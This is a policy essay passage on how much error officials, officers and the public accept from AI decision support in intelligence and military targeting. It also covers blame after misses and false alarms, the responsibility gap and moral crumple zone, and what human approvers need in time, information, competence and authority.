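Another of their proposals could hide information that decision-makers need. Analysts would reduce the technical measurements to the model's accuracy and its past consistency, then combine those two into one rating of statistical confidence. A busy minister may well prefer one rating, but a system that misses many attacks could get the same rating as one that raises many false alarms, and the minister might tolerate only one of them. The report could give both error rates in one sentence, such as "the system finds nine in ten real campaigns, and half of its alerts are false".

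The study shows what a small group of officials said they wanted. It can't show how much the AI label mattered, because the researchers did not give a comparison group the same intelligence from a human source. The participants also knew that researchers were watching. Hughes and colleagues expect that officials may ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar. An agency should not relax its requirements for that reason alone, because familiarity with a system is not evidence of its accuracy.

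### How much error officers and the public accept

US officers care about human control as well as accuracy. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer rated nine hypothetical military uses of AI that varied randomly in precision, autonomy, casualties and other features. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* appears to describe the same survey and reports nearly 100 responses, with more than 800 ratings, from a convenience sample.

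On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust in AI rose from 0.59 for systems of moderate precision to 0.70 for the most precise. It rose almost as much, from 0.59 to 0.68, when a system shared control with people instead of acting fully autonomously. Officers trusted AI less when people operated it manually, so more human control did not always increase trust. International regulation added about 0.09 compared with no regulation. An agency might gain about as much trust from shared control or outside oversight as from a large improvement in precision.

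One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent from any strike system "without a human to hold accountable". That standard could still allow nearly 50 wrong targets a day at the Iran campaign's opening pace. The survey's scenario described Army forces using a new AI technology in a large war, although Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions. The survey is better evidence of officers' general attitudes to military AI than of what they would accept from software that drafts assessments.

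Civilians' preferences can change sharply when they learn the relative error rates. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, asked 999 American adults whether a commander should attack a suspected insurgent camp with a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone. Only 7 percent of those told nothing about risk chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled when people learned that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and rose another tenfold when the autonomous drone was modestly safer. These odds imply that support rose to about 13 percent and then to about 61 percent. A much larger safety advantage did not clearly increase support further.

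Part of the initial opposition came from beliefs about error. A separate sample of 300 people estimated the risk of misidentification, on average, at 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the remote-controlled one. But most people still preferred a human pilot when the risks were equal, so those beliefs do not explain all of the opposition. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, found similar responses to information about risk in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China.

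Most people seem less worried about decision support than about autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries on how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, including identifying targets for air strikes. A defence system that destroyed enemy units without human intervention got the least support in every country. A belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions predicted opposition to that system but had almost no relationship with support for the six uses as a whole. The survey did not give error rates, so it does not show how many mistakes people would accept from targeting software.

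Hospitals provide a more direct comparison of acceptable error rates. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (2023) describes a Copenhagen hospital where new software for assessing knee arthritis misclassified its first patient. In a survey that followed, the radiology department's staff would accept an error rate of 11.3 percent from people but only 6.8 percent from AI, which is about 40 percent lower. The University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* reports on a Swedish survey in which doctors and the public also said that AI must perform better than physicians. Neither survey involved intelligence work, where errors can be harder to discover and an enemy may try to cause them.

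### Blame after misses and false alarms

How much blame officials face for a miss or a false alarm depends heavily on which happened last. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong". Critics blamed US agencies for not foreseeing the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for reporting weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have. Such blame encourages the swings described earlier, with more warnings after a miss and fewer after a false alarm.

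Suppose an office gets 1,000 reports of possible attacks, 30 of them real, and gives each a well-calibrated probability. The invented figures below apply the formula that sets a decision threshold from the harm of each type of error, and show what happens as officials change how bad they consider a miss.

| Situation | A miss counts as | Threshold | Real attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
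| After a missed attack | 99 false alarms | 1% | 3 | 373 |
| Before any scandal | 19 false alarms | 5% | 12 | 82 |
| After a false alarm | 4 false alarms | 20% | 20 | 10 |

The analysts are equally good at telling real threats from false ones in all three rows. An inquiry that examined only missed attacks would see them fall from 12 to 3 and might praise the reform without noticing that false alarms had more than quadrupled. The next inquiry might examine the false alarms and push the office in the opposite direction.

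Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraq found a tendency to overreact to earlier errors, which created a risk of worst-case estimates. This supports Tetlock and Mellers's account, but the Iraq error had several causes, and two failures in a row can't prove that blame for the first caused the second. Agencies may also change their thresholds for good reasons. If officials learn from an attack that misses do more harm than they had believed, issuing more warnings may be the right response.

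Tetlock and Mellers want the political parties to agree on measures of accuracy that keep judgements of probability separate from judgements of value. An analyst would report a 3 percent chance of attack, and elected officials would decide whether 3 percent justified closing an airport. If she reported 10 percent because she feared blame for missing an attack, the officials might add their own margin of caution without knowing she had already added one.

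AI could make these swings faster. Changing the habits of hundreds of analysts takes months, but an engineer can change a threshold for every user in a minute. After a scandal, an agency should publish, or at least record, the rates of misses and false alarms before and after any change. If misses fell and false alarms did not rise, the system has probably improved, but if one fell and the other rose, the agency may only have moved the threshold.

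### Accountability for outcomes and for process

An organisation can hold people accountable for results or for how they worked. Under outcome accountability, a reviewer answers for whether the targets she approved were military. Under process accountability, she answers for whether she opened the latest image and consulted another source. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that accountability does not always improve judgement, because its effect depends on its type. They cite a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know in advance that they must justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. A reviewer who knows that her commander wants a long target list may think mostly about how to defend one.

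Psychologists have often found that holding people accountable for outcomes makes their judgement worse. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested this over a longer period in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be accountable for outcomes, process, both or neither during a ten-month tournament. Those accountable for outcomes became more accurate than those accountable for process, and the gap grew with time. Process accountability made people better at sharing useful knowledge, and combining the two kept some of the benefits of each.

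The tournament's forecasters learned the correct answers and could improve. A reviewer of search results can also get feedback, because a colleague can read the reports and see whether they were useful. A reviewer of targets may never learn whether the man killed was a militant, so an agency can't rely on outcomes alone. It could check her process routinely and have a separate office investigate a random sample of the targets she approved.

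People can game either kind of accountability. A reviewer who answers only for wrong targets can get a perfect record by rejecting everything, so the agency must also count the real targets she rejects. If she answers only for process, she can open an image, wait a minute and click "approve" without examining it. Still, accountability for accuracy can make people more careful with automated advice. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) cites experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people held accountable for accuracy checked more and made fewer errors.

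### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict its behaviour well enough. A machine that keeps learning may act on rules that neither its manufacturer nor its operator wrote or could foresee. If it does harm, nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

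Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in a 2007 paper called "Killer Robots". He asked who would be responsible if such a weapon did something that would otherwise be a war crime, and rejected three candidates. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose the wrong targets. The commander did not choose the target and could not predict the choice. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow held that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

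Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka summarise two kinds of reply. One is that programmers and commanders remain responsible for their own choices, such as releasing a weapon without regard for the law. Marcus Schulzke adds that armies already share responsibility this way, since civilian and military leaders set the limits within which soldiers act. The second reply is that a war can be just even when nobody can answer for a particular death. If an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers would, a ban based on responsibility would lead to more civilian deaths.

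The argument that people are responsible for a program's errors because of their own choices is stronger when someone has measured the error rate. An official who approves a program with a 4 percent error rate can expect about 20 of 500 recommendations to be wrong, even if no one can predict which ones. She chose to accept that risk and can fairly answer for it. If the real rate is 12 percent because the testers used unrealistic images, the testers should answer for the difference. A much smaller gap in responsibility remains, for errors that no reasonable test would have revealed.

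Even when a person approves each recommendation from a decision support system, responsibility can be unclear if each participant relied on someone else to check. The disagreement over who should have caught the old record in the Minab case illustrates this.

### The moral crumple zone

An organisation can also blame the wrong person. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a "moral crumple zone", in which responsibility falls on a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on operators who had struggled with confusing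 automated systems.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how hard it can be to divide blame. An Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but repeatedly misclassified her. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was clearly at fault, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But the company had chosen to rely on one person to watch a car that seldom needed her, and people are known to be bad at that kind of work.

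Analysts who approve AI recommendations are at serious risk of being blamed for errors caused partly by the software and the pace of work. If a reviewer has 20 seconds for each target and approves a wrong one, an inquiry can name and discipline her without changing either. The next reviewer will probably make similar mistakes. The agency will appear to have held someone accountable, but it won't have reduced the error rate.

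Armed forces can have good reason to hold people responsible for things they did not directly control, if those people had the power to make them less likely. Kahn writes that militaries already have rules for assigning responsibility when ships run aground or planes crash, and will write similar rules for autonomous systems. A ship's captain may answer for a grounding that happened while she slept, which encourages her to train the crew and choose a safe route, because she has authority over both. A junior reviewer who can't slow the flow of recommendations or change the software has no comparable power, so punishing her gives the people who can do those things little reason to act.

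### What a human approver needs

US Directive 505 keeps staff responsible for how they use AI findings, but assigning responsibility does not give them the means to exercise it. A Stanley Center article describes meaningful human control as giving operators adequate information for "deliberate, conscious, timely decisions". Jungherr and colleagues add that a person must be able to understand the system, monitor it, step in and answer for the result. If an approver lacks the information, time, competence or authority to do this, their signature is weak evidence that anyone checked the recommendation.

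**Time** is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a system makes 600 recommendations during a ten-hour shift with 10 reviewers. The reviewers have 100 working hours between them, or 10 minutes per recommendation. If each reviewer spends two hours on breaks and handovers, that falls to 8 minutes. If 200 recommendations arrive in the first hour and must be answered within it, the reviewers have only 3 minutes for each. If one commander has to sign all 600 personally, she has one minute for each.

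Whether 10 minutes is enough depends on the task. It may be plenty for judging whether a report is relevant. But suppose that checking a proposed target requires finding a recent image, reading the original record and consulting an independent source, and that this takes 25 minutes. The figures below assume that 4 percent of recommendations are wrong, that this full check catches 80 percent of the errors, and that a hurried 10-minute check catches 30 percent.

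| Arrangement | Reviewers | Recommendations reviewed | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried check of everything | 10 | 600 | about 17 |
| Full check of everything | 25 | 600 | about 5 |
| Full check, with the rest held back | 10 | 240 | about 2 |

The agency could call any of these arrangements "human approval", but hurried reviewers approve more than three times as many wrong targets as reviewers who fully check the same list. An agency that can't find 15 more reviewers can hold back 360 recommendations, though that may let some real targets escape. It should make that choice openly rather than leave reviewers to rush through the full list.

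Checking can also take so long that the software saves little time. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of American public defenders, gives the example of AI that searches video for evidence. Where there was once a single dashcam recording, there are now sometimes twelve streams of footage, and a lawyer would have to spend hours watching them to be sure that the AI had missed nothing. An agency in that position has to accept some unchecked output or give up most of the time it hoped to save.

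A reviewer needs more information than a score. If she sees "launcher, 94 percent" and the image that produced the score, she can judge whether the object looks like a launcher, but she can't tell whether the image is three years old or whether the enemy has been putting out decoys nearby. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did. An intelligence agency might therefore gain more by showing a reviewer a target's history than a second AI score.

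**Competence** includes knowing how to combine the system's judgement with one's own. The radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and also treated them as independent of their own information. Suppose launchers and decoys are equally common, and an analyst thinks an image favours a launcher by 4 to 1. A program analyses the same image and also gives odds of 4 to 1. If she treats the two opinions as independent, she multiplies the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94 percent. But if the program used only features she had already considered, the correct figure is still 4 to 1, or 80 percent. With a threshold of 91 percent for target nomination, this mistake alone would put the object on the list.

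Senior officials may lack this kind of competence. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence given to Britain's Covid inquiry that Boris Johnson struggled to understand statistics and graphs while prime minister. They recommend basic training for senior officials and short optional briefings before high-stakes meetings. The officials who most need a briefing may skip an optional one, so an agency could require one before an official's first approval.

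**Authority** means that the approver can say no without suffering for it. Suppose a reviewer rejects a recommendation to target a launcher, and the launcher later fires. The log shows that she overruled a correct recommendation, while a colleague who approved a wrong target can say that he followed the system. She may learn to approve doubtful cases even if she has been ordered to use her own judgement. To prevent this, the agency should judge both reviewers by what they could have known at the time. A reviewer also needs the power to halt the system's recommendations when she finds a fault that probably affects others. Otherwise she can only reject them one at a time, while her colleagues may approve others with the same fault.

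### Whether a stricter standard for machines is a bias

Some of the extra strictness towards machines is reasonable. A supervisor can question an analyst about a mistake, retrain her or move her to other work, but may have no comparable way to find out why a program made an error. The program's errors may also be harder to anticipate. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) describes experiments in which people rated software that had made either plausible misses or implausible ones, such as overlooking someone in plain view. A train operator can send extra staff on foggy days, but misses that follow no obvious pattern are much harder to prepare for.

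But a lower error rate is often the wrong remedy for these problems. If an agency cuts the permitted error rate from 4 to 2 percent because nobody can explain the errors, it will still be unable to explain the rest. It would do better to require a record of sources, a way to reproduce each output and a test for unusual failures. The agency can then base the permitted error rate on the harm that errors cause.

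Other reasons for strictness are harder to defend. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments by Dietvorst and Bharti, who found that people care more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one than about an equal difference between two bad forecasts. Participants would pay extra for a better chance of a perfect forecast even if it did not raise their expected earnings. Suppose an analyst's estimates of troop numbers are exactly right half the time and wrong by 4,000 the other half, while a program's are always wrong by 2,000. Their average errors are equal, but people with this preference would choose the analyst.

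That choice can be sensible if only an exact answer is useful. An artillery crew that needs a target's position to within 10 metres gains nothing from a program that is always off by 50 metres. But if a planner uses the troop estimates to order supplies, and large shortages do much more harm than small ones, the program is the better choice. An agency can settle such cases by asking how the harm grows with the size of the error.

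As with self-driving cars, waiting for a better machine can also do harm. A program with an 8 percent error rate would fail the Copenhagen department staff's standard for AI. But if the staff made errors at the 11.3 percent rate they would accept from people, rejecting the program would expose patients to about 33 more errors in every 1,000 cases. An official might still reject it for self-protection, because a machine's first serious error would make headlines, while the staff's errors are routine.

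The public surveys suggest that accountability explains less of the aversion to machines than one might expect. In a supplementary survey by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 57 percent of 1,037 Americans said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but people who believed this were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone. In the main experiment, telling participants that officers would answer for unlawful deaths also made no significant difference, though the message may have been too brief to reassure them. Even if the public cares little about accountability, an agency needs it to find and correct errors.

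An agency can test its officials for bias by giving them all the same assessments, track records and source notes, but telling half of them that an analyst wrote the assessments and the other half that an AI system did. If officials ask for more corroboration only when they think an AI system was the author, the agency should ask them why they need it. Concern about hidden common errors would be a good reason, and the agency could test for those errors. If nobody can name a risk that the track record and source notes don't address, the stricter standard is probably a bias.
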